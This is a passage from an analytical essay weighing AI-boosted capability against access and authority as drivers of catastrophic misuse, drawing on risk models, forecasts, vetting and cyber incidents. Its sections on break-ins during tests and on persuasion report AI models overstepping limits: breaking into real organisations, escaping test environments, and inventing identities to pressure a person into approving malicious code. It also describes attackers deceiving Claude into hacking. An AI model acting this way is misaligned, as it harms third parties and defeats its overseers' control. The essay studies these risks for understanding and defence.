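Authority does not fit into the same multiplication. A lone saboteur needs no authority over anyone, so a score of zero for authority should not reduce the threat to zero. An official with neither skill nor access can still be dangerous, because other people supply both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) objects to multiplying factors such as capability and access in one universal formula, because which factors matter depends on the pathway, as authority illustrates.

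Multiplying the factors within each route and then combining the routes makes more sense. Suppose a manager with no skill or access orders an insider like the one in the worked example to carry out the act, and there is a 10% chance that the insider obeys. The manager's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is as high as a novice could reach with perfect skill. If AI improves the insider's skill, the manager's chance rises to 8%. If an obedient machine with that improved skill and the same access replaced the insider, the manager's chance would be 80%. In this example, AI raises the manager's chance more by removing the possibility of refusal than by improving the insider's skill.

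A person with two independent routes fails only if both fail:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two independent routes have chances of 5% and 8%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12.6%, slightly less than their sum. Adding is therefore a fair approximation across separate routes with small chances, but a poor way to combine the factors that one route requires.

### How forecasters turn uplift into risk

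Trials can estimate some of the terms in these calculations, but not how many people are willing or how often they would get access. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concludes that the connections between a model's capabilities and risk are too complex for a direct formula to be feasible. It instead breaks a scenario into parameters and uses a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, to estimate how AI would change them. To save effort, it leaves out some parameters that AI could hardly change, such as a probability that was already very high.

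Parry and colleagues asked forecasters more directly about the link between uplift and risk. The 77 forecasters who predicted the results of Hong's trial also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them. The group's median fell to 0.2%.

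The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak under hypothetical results from a future trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, their median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. If 50% of novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

These answers suggest that forecasters saw novices' laboratory skill as one of several sources of risk. If a third of the original risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same, a fivefold improvement in their success would raise the total risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and a tenfold improvement would raise it to 1.2%. These figures are close to the medians that Parry's team reported, although the forecasters did not give such a breakdown. The forecasters might also have taken a striking trial result as a sign that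 AI was helping trained people more.

Righetti estimates a much larger proportional increase in risk for a narrower threat. His model covers individuals and very small groups who deliberately start an epidemic, and it multiplies six parameters, including the chance that the authorities would stop an attempt. In his AI scenario, an extra 10% of science and technology graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could also help them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less than the number of capable people partly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

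The two results differ less in percentage points than in multiples. Parry's forecasters added 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk for a fivefold uplift, and Righetti added about 0.85. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model put the increase at 0.5 points, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The studies define the outbreak and the uplift differently, so the agreement is only rough. Parry's forecasters started from a higher figure that included accidents and other causes, which helps explain why their multiple was smaller.

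Forecasters have little past experience to check such numbers against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that specialists are the most valid source of estimates but are scarce, and that groups of experts disagree. Workshop participants considered using superforecasters or experts simulated by language models instead. It is still unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift at a particular step of an attack, and nobody has worked out how to calibrate these estimates against real outcomes. Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI.

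## The argument that access and authority matter more than intelligence

Righetti's estimate of the risk rises sevenfold with AI, mainly because many more people acquire the skill to attempt an attack. A sceptic might say that he is counting the wrong thing. On this view, knowledge was only ever part of the difficulty, and the people to worry about are those who already have the keys or can give the orders. The argument has five steps:

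1. Causing a catastrophe requires steps in the physical or institutional world, such as obtaining a material, entering a guarded building or getting people to obey an order.
2. Thinking alone does not complete those steps.
3. AI spreads knowledge much more widely than it spreads materials or positions.
4. So as AI improves, lack of knowledge stops fewer people, and access and authority become the binding constraints.
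5. So the people who hold access or authority are the main threat.

The first three steps are premises and the last two are conclusions. Even if step 4 is true, step 5 may be false. Most people cannot empty a bank vault because they cannot get into it, but that doesn't mean bank staff commit most vault thefts. The staff's share of thefts also depends on how many staff there are, how many of them want to steal, and how often outsiders get in.

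### Intelligence and power

The best-known related argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also think that debates about AI focus too much on intelligence, and that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan has continued to make this case, including in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Ezra Klein Show.

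The two drew this distinction mainly to discuss whether people could lose control of AI. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and they want to stop capable systems from gaining too much power. The distinction only partly supports the five-step argument when applied to human attackers, because power in this sense includes whatever technology adds to a person's abilities. An outsider who gets a better model becomes more powerful without gaining access to anything else.

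On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A marketer and a thief might ask for the same persuasive email. They would put the main defences at later stages of an attack, such as filters and secure browsers for fraudulent emails, and checks on purchases of materials for biological weapons.

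This problem is probably worse with insiders. A safety engineer at a chemical plant has good reason to ask a model what could go wrong there, and a malicious engineer could ask the same question. The question would look more unusual from someone with no connection to the plant. If so, a model's refusals hinder outsiders more than insiders, which is a reason to take step 5 seriously.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, rejects the distinction. Its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, concedes that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But it argues that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew. The group thinks AI could become so much smarter than people that the difficult comparisons stop mattering, and that AI companies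 could then use it to get past other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. The case for access and authority has the same limit because it is about people using AI that resembles today's models. It may not hold for AI that is far more capable.

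### Resilience or restriction

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the two authors' view to policy. It responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. By the two authors' account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable abilities could justify extraordinary restrictions on companies.

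One of Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known arguments is that organisations' slow adoption of AI may delay its effect on jobs. They concede that this argument does not apply to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well defenders prepare.

They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They think restrictions on models would delay wider access by a few months at most, and that enforcing them for longer would require increasing control over what companies and researchers can release.

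They would rather governments invested in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Against cyberattacks, they want schools, hospitals and power grid operators to get help finding their weaknesses. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a separate case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so a country's gains from AI will depend on how much remains after losses from accidents and misuse.

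The comparison with uranium is a good argument for guarding things people can't copy. But a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas regulating a few companies is simpler. A government that rejects restrictions might then fail to build resilience as well.

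The 2025 essay also goes too far in saying that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. The novices in Zhang's trial could all search the internet, and they did far better when they also had AI. Hong's laboratory trial gives the essay's claim more support.

People who worry about authority have another reason to be wary of restrictions. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that limits on access to advanced models could concentrate power and give governments political leverage over AI companies. Letting only a few executives and officials use the best AI reduces the danger from outsiders but increases the danger from those few people.

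Resilience also offers weak protection against the people with the most authority. Screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA would not stop a government that has its own laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they say little about this problem.

### Digital attacks and robots

The first premise is false for some large harms. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm infected tens of millions of computers and caused damage that rough estimates put in the billions of dollars. Its creator, Onel de Guzman, was a young man in Manila with no important job and little money. He later said he had wanted to steal passwords to use the internet for free. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention 15-year-olds who took down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years.

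Supporters of the premise can reply that such attacks have mostly caused financial losses rather than deaths. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths, though it called this a crude measure of patient harm. To kill many people, a digital attack generally has to disrupt something physical, such as a water supply, where staff may be able to step in.

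This argument reasonably supports the premise for mass casualties, but it doesn't cover economic damage, which can also be catastrophic. An attacker who wants to do purely digital damage may need little beyond skill and an internet connection, so capability is much more likely to be what limits them.

Robots could weaken the second premise by letting AI do physical work. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), cites heavy investment and rapid progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that physical work is safe from AI. A good enough robot could make up for an attacker's lack of manual skill. But the attacker would first have to get the robot, and owning one would not give them access to guarded buildings or controlled materials. Robots would mostly help people who already have access but lack practical skill.

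### How hard are materials to get?

The third premise, that intelligence can spread faster than access or authority, is hard to deny. A new model can reach millions of people in a day, but the supply of enriched uranium does not grow because more people understand it. Positions of authority are even scarcer, since a country has only one defence minister however many of its citizens use AI.

Step 4 also requires that materials be hard to get, since otherwise access would not be the binding constraint. Some controls are weaker than they appear. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported on a test of the licensing system for radioactive material. Its investigators applied for licences in the names of three invented companies, and regulators rejected two and approved one. The material could contaminate an area but could not produce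 a nuclear explosion.

Some materials are much harder to obtain than others. Guards protect weapons-grade uranium, but many chemicals and laboratory supplies have ordinary uses and thousands of legitimate buyers. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for better screening and tracking suggest that they consider the present checks inadequate. If AI makes the necessary knowledge easy to get and the materials are too, neither capability nor access is the binding constraint, and safety would depend largely on how few people want to cause a catastrophe.

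### Vetting and deterrence

According to step 5, people in trusted positions are the main threat, but employers choose these people carefully and keep monitoring them. The US military runs a Personnel Reliability Program for those who work with nuclear weapons. Commanders and medical staff assess them continually and can remove anyone whose behaviour raises doubts. In 1975 the military removed about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people, most often for drug abuse.

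Even good screening makes many mistakes when dangerous people are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people hold sensitive jobs and ten of them would one day try to cause great harm. A screening process that catches eight of the ten but also flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 5,000 harmless people, so only about one in 600 of the people it flags would be dangerous. An employer who removed them all would cut the danger by 80%, but about 5,000 people who had done nothing would lose their jobs. The other two dangerous people would keep their jobs and have clean records.

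Screening has missed serious cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Andreas Lubitz, who crashed the Germanwings flight, had hidden doctors' sick notes from his airline. In 2011, an expert panel that reviewed Bruce Ivins's psychiatric records reported that his history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance if the Army had known about it. That criticism of the Army's vetting holds whether or not he sent the anthrax letters.

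Vetting is also weakest for some of the people with the most authority. The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without ever having passed a background investigation. Voters choose the president, and they may care more about taxes than about a candidate's emotional stability.

People in trusted positions usually have more to lose than outsiders. An employee who causes a disaster could lose their career and reputation and spend many years in prison, although none of this would deter someone who, like Lubitz, intends to die.

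Having a lot to lose can even make a leader reckless. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some leaders expect severe punishment even after a modest defeat, so they have reason to keep fighting a losing war, because a worse defeat would add little to their punishment. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office might take risks that a more secure president would refuse.

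Vetting and deterrence reduce the number of willing insiders, and a simple inequality shows how much that matters. Let *I* be the number of willing insiders, *O* the number of willing outsiders, and *a* the chance that an outsider gains access. If AI gives everyone enough skill, and insiders already have the access they need, insiders are the greater total threat only when:

*I* > *O* × *a*

Suppose there are 1,000 insiders and 10 million outsiders, and the same fraction of each group is willing. Insiders are the greater total threat only if an outsider has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining access. If vetting and deterrence removed nine out of ten willing insiders, that chance would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

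An outsider's chance of getting weapons-grade uranium may well be that low, which would fit the record of thefts by insiders. But materials on open sale are much easier to get, so step 5 is probably false for harms that require only those materials.

### The insider who lacks skill

Insiders can also fail because they don't know enough. In Hong's trial, untrained people had much of an insider's physical access, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the core tasks. Real laboratory employees would start from a better position, because they usually have some training and can now use better models.

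AI may be especially useful to someone who already has a relevant job. An employee knows how their workplace operates in practice and can notice when a model's general advice does not fit it.

If AI turns a harmless employee into a dangerous one, that is a reason to worry more about insiders. It also weakens the claim that intelligence matters less than access and authority, because a lack of capability had kept that employee harmless.

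### A brilliant prisoner and a mediocre official

Suppose a brilliant scientist in prison and a mediocre official both want to cause mass deaths. The official runs a government department responsible for dangerous sites. Each gets the same advanced AI on a computer with no internet connection.

The official is much more dangerous than the prisoner, who may understand exactly what a plan would require but cannot leave the cell to carry it out. The official can visit sites, request documents and give instructions, and the AI can explain technical reports that the official could not understand before.

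If the prisoner and the official both lose the AI, the threat from the prisoner hardly changes, because it was already close to zero. The official becomes less dangerous, although a senior official could still ask the department's experts to explain the reports. If the official keeps the AI but loses the job, the threat falls much more, because the official is then an ordinary citizen with a good model, like the novices in the trials.

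Now suppose the official has the job back, but a second person must approve any unusual order. The official has to deceive or persuade that person. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in tests of AI persuasion have often had to give up little or nothing, so the results may not apply to dangerous requests. If their prediction is wrong, the approval rule will offer less protection than it does today. If obedient machines replace both the second person and the staff, the official no longer needs to persuade anyone.

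A connection to the outside world changes the prisoner's position most. Internet access would let the prisoner reach other people and their computers, although how far a brilliant mind could get that way is disputed. A prisoner with loyal followers could be dangerous even without brilliance. In May 2006, jailed leaders of the PCC, a Brazilian gang, had authority over its members and used mobile phones to organise them in attacks across the state of São Paulo. More than 500 people died in about ten days, many of them killed by police or in suspected reprisals.

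The comparison favours the official partly because a prisoner has almost no access. A gifted outsider who is free has money, an internet connection and the chance to apply for jobs, so the gap between a real outsider and a real official would be smaller.

The official's lack of ability may also matter less as AI improves. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. An official who did the same would combine the model's judgement with the authority of the office.

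### The claim that survives

The argument is strongest for harms that require a closely guarded material, entry to a protected place or the obedience of other people. If two people with the same intent use the same AI, and it can explain most of what they need to know, the one with the necessary access or authority is more dangerous, even if the other is far more intelligent.

For harms of this kind, guarding materials and limiting what one person can do or order alone should give more lasting protection than trying to keep knowledge scarce. Insiders also pose the greater total threat if a willing outsider's chance of gaining access is smaller than the ratio of willing insiders to willing outsiders.

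## The argument that enough skill can obtain access

Whether insiders are the greater total threat depends on how often outsiders gain access, and greater skill might let them gain it more often. For example, a burglar who can open any lock can get into a bank without working there. On this view, capability matters most because a capable enough person can acquire access and authority.

The argument rests on three premises:

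1. Outsiders lack access because of obstacles such as passwords, fences, prices and suspicious officials.
2. Enough skill can overcome these obstacles.
3. AI makes skill cheap, people can copy it at once, and it is improving fast.

If all three are true, outsiders with AI should find it increasingly easy to get what they need, perhaps including positions of authority. An ordinary employee's access would no longer give them much advantage over a gifted outsider.

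The third premise is the best supported, since copying software costs almost nothing and open-weight models match the best public ones within months. The second is harder to assess because of the word "enough". Whenever an attacker fails, a supporter of the argument can say that the attacker was not skilled enough, which makes the premise true by definition and useless for prediction. To make it testable, a supporter would have to specify how much skill it takes to overcome a particular obstacle and whether AI can supply that skill.

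An outsider can turn skill into access by breaking into a system, by persuading or deceiving someone who already has access, or by buying access with earned or stolen money. Most of the evidence on AI comes from computer break-ins.

### Break-ins that people ordered

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation, detected in September 2025, that the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. AI then did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

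The group succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The case is good evidence that AI can replace a hacking team's labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace the team's skill, because people built the system that directed the model and the group, being state-backed, probably had experienced hackers.

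Other attackers had less support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them for money. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic considered this criminal sophisticated, but another had only basic coding skills. That person sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and apparently lacked the skill to make it work without AI.

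By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, suspected members of a criminal collective used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

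All of these cases were misuse, though none came close to causing mass casualties. They support the second premise for ordinary computer networks. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own products, so its reports can't show how often attackers with AI fail. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to create a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it widely, but whose own mistakes probably got in the way.

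Access also produced capability in some of these cases. In one, attackers stole their victims' credentials for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, an attacker used AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker had broken into the victim's cloud systems before setting up the agents. An attacker may therefore need some access before AI can help them get more, so capability is not always the starting point.

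### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI models also broke into real organisations that nobody had meant to attack. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

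Models from Meta and Google did much the same, also in cybersecurity tests, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). One outside company, Irregular, was involved in the tests for all three developers, so the incidents may partly reflect its mistakes.

OpenAI apologised for the separate Australian case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

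The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

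None of these incidents was misuse, because no person intended to harm the organisations involved. Anthropic at first described its own cases as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. The cause matters less than the result for the argument about capability, since a malicious person could deliberately direct a similar model at a real target.

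The models got in without exceptional skill. Claude exploited basic weaknesses in the three organisations' security and found no complex flaws. At least two of the organisations had not noticed. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, and it stopped when it recognised that the company was real. These incidents show that many organisations have poor defences. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model could enter a particular well-defended system, although OpenAI's models did use a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment.

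For the tests, Anthropic also switched off the safeguards that come with its public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. But an attacker with a similarly capable open-weight model would not face them.

### Finding flaws and using them

If AI skill turned directly into access, attackers should be exploiting far more software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

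If attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of recorded flaws while the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit would also double, from 700 to 1,400. The steady share is evidence against the fear that attackers with AI would soon exploit most of the flaws that anyone finds, but it does not show that attacks have stayed rare.

The share is also a poor measure of damage, because a single flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations. It leaves out secret flaws and unnoticed attacks. Some flaws from late 2026 may become useful to attackers later, which would raise the year's share.

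An emergency in October tested how quickly attackers could use a newly found flaw. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had reported after security audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word had leaked early, and many feared that criminals with AI would attack before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

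By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some attackers clearly had the skill to use the flaws, so something else must explain why they had not done so widely. Quick action by defenders is a plausible reason. But five days is a short time, and an attacker who breaks in quietly may go unnoticed for months. The case also doesn't show what happens when attackers find a flaw first and defenders get no warning.

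Defenders are struggling to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even after maintainers release a fix, users remain exposed to the flaw until they install it.

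Large companies may be able to fix flaws as fast as AI models find them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). A volunteer who maintains a small program cannot work at that pace. Until someone fixes a flaw, an attacker with a comparable model may also find it, which is one argument for letting defenders use new models first.

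### Why guarded materials are different

A hacker can usually try again after failing, but a burglar may be under arrest. The difference affects how much extra skill is worth. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of success on each attempt from 0.1% to 1%. A hacker who can make 500 independent attempts from abroad has the following chance of at least one success:

- Without AI: 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%
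- With AI: 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%

Suppose a burglar at a guarded site has the same chance of success on each attempt as the hacker, but half of all failures end in arrest. With AI, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 49.5% chance of arrest and a 49.5% chance of leaving the burglar free to try again. The burglar's chance of ever succeeding is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 49.5), or about 2%, compared with about 0.2% without AI. The same tenfold improvement in skill adds about 60 percentage points to the hacker's chance of ever succeeding and less than two to the burglar's.

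The numbers are invented, and a real burglar could plan better than this one. But the hacker has other advantages. A criminal who wants money can attack whichever company has the weakest defences, while someone who wants weapons-grade uranium has only a few sites to choose from. A hacker can also copy data and leave the original in place, while someone who steals uranium has to carry it out of the building, and the owner can notice that it has gone.

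No hacker is publicly known to have obtained weapons-grade material, and insiders took part in nearly all the known thefts that Bunn studied. A break-in at a software company is therefore poor evidence that AI could get someone into a nuclear store. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

The argument is stronger for things that people can buy or make. The US investigators who got a licence for radioactive material in an invented company's name needed a convincing story but no inside position. Scientists can sometimes make a biological material without a sample of it. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. In such cases skill replaces access to the sample, but the maker still needs a laboratory and supplies. The main external barrier is then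 suppliers' checks on their customers.

### Automated laboratories and hired help

An outsider without a laboratory could try to use someone else's. Some companies run laboratories where robots carry out experiments that customers order online. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, connected a system based on GPT-4 to laboratory robots. The system planned and successfully ran some well-known chemical reactions, although people still had to move samples between machines.

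In a larger project in 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed experiments to improve a common way of making proteins. Robots ran more than 36,000 reactions, though people still handled the chemicals, and the cost of the process fell by 40%.

Such laboratories could supply the manual skill that many novices in Hong's trial lacked, so they weaken one of the main reasons to doubt that AI can help beginners. They are a poorer substitute for access, because a customer can use the robots only if the laboratory's owner agrees. The owner can check who the customer is, refuse an order and keep a record of the work. A customer might lie, so the protection depends on how good these checks are.

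Money can also buy help from people, and skilled attackers can get money. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

Anthropic found that North Korean operatives had also used Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies. They could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their positions. The need to train enough workers had limited the scheme, and AI removed that limit. The regime wanted their wages, but the jobs also gave each operative insider access through a company account.

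This is the clearest case of AI-supplied skill producing an employee's access. It worked for remote jobs that people can do under a false name. An applicant for a job at a nuclear plant has to appear in person and pass a background check. The operatives also had a government's support, which a lone outsider would not have.

Attackers cannot always buy what they want. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) says that al-Qaeda, while based in Sudan, apparently bought a cylinder that the seller claimed held weapons-grade uranium. The asking price was $1.5 million, and the contents were fake. A better scientist might have recognised the fraud before paying, but al-Qaeda would still have had no uranium from the deal.

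A model can have trouble getting money. During one of the 2026 test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number. All of them failed, although it completed the task by another route. Hiring helpers adds a further risk, since each one may ask questions or go to the police. AI reduces the number of people an attacker has to trust if it can do their work, but it can't replace the person who controls the access the attacker needs.

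### Persuasion and authority

An outsider may try to persuade whoever controls access to grant it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, found a back door in XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux computers use. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project. Other accounts, probably fake, had urged its overworked volunteer maintainer to accept more help, and the maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan a trusted role. Freund found the back door before it had spread to most Linux users.

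The XZ case shows that a patient outsider can become an insider without breaking in or even meeting anyone. A person can win trust in only a few projects at a time, while AI agents might try the same approach on hundreds of maintainers. If each attempt has a small, independent chance of success, the calculation for the hacker with 500 attempts also applies.

There is little evidence so far that agents can do this on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In one case, according to ABC News, an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

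Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm. Like the other test incidents, these were not misuse. The failures are weak evidence that agents are bad at persuasion, because some of the 19 instances may not have involved persuading anyone. And if each had an independent 10% chance of success, all 19 would fail about 14% of the time.

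AI appears more persuasive in controlled experiments. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) describes an online quiz in which participants could earn money for correct answers. A Claude model was better than paid human persuaders at steering them towards both right and wrong answers. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not out-persuade trained people. But quiz takers who trusted the model risked only a small bonus, whereas a guard who lets a stranger into a vault risks prison and has usually been trained in how to refuse.

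Deception can also let people without authority use someone else's. In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated fakes on a video call to impersonate the chief financial officer and other colleagues of an employee at the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong. The employee believed the callers were real and transferred about $25 million on their instructions.

Authority gained by impersonating an executive usually ends when someone phones the real one. It is most dangerous when a single person, or a software agent that checks only which account sent an order, can immediately do something irreversible. The Arup employee was also doing something that finance staff do every day, whereas an order to release a poison would be far more likely to make someone ask a colleague.

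Lasting authority is harder to get through skill because people compete for it. AI could help an outsider campaign for office or win promotion, but it would also help their rivals. A person with a much better model than anyone else could gain an advantage, so the argument that skill can obtain authority is stronger when only a few people can use the best AI.

### Where skill replaces access today

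In the earlier scoring example, capability could replace missing access at half its value, but the evidence suggests the rate varies too much between targets for one number to be useful. For a poorly defended computer network, skill already replaces access almost completely, and AI can supply most of that skill. The same is increasingly true of remote jobs where the employer never meets the applicant.

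A skilled attacker can sometimes get into a well-defended network, but may need time, money and several attempts. Access to materials on sale depends largely on whether the seller checks the buyer's story. An outsider who is good at inventing such stories has an advantage, and AI can help write them.

Skill is least likely to obtain weapons-grade material or command over the people who would have to carry out a mass killing. For digital harm, including some attacks on infrastructure, lack of access is already becoming less of a barrier to outsiders. An outsider's most plausible route to closely guarded materials is still to find an insider who will help, and better AI could make the most difference in persuading or paying that person.

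## What terrorist plots and sabotage cases show

Most of the terrorists known to have used AI were preparing conventional attacks, such as bombings, that required no inside position, and few were trying to get into a guarded site. Their cases are therefore better evidence about whether AI makes attackers more competent than about whether it gets them access. Sabotage cases are a better test of access, because a saboteur usually has to reach equipment that somebody else controls.

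### Plots in Europe and North America

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning an attack on a school and alleged that AI had been used in the possible planning. The arrest opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. By ICCT's count, people planning terrorist or other extremist attacks in North America and Europe have used generative AI in eleven or more plots since the beginning of 2025, and its analysis covers twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped. The analysis concentrates on how people prepared for violence and leaves out propaganda, which many militants already make with AI.

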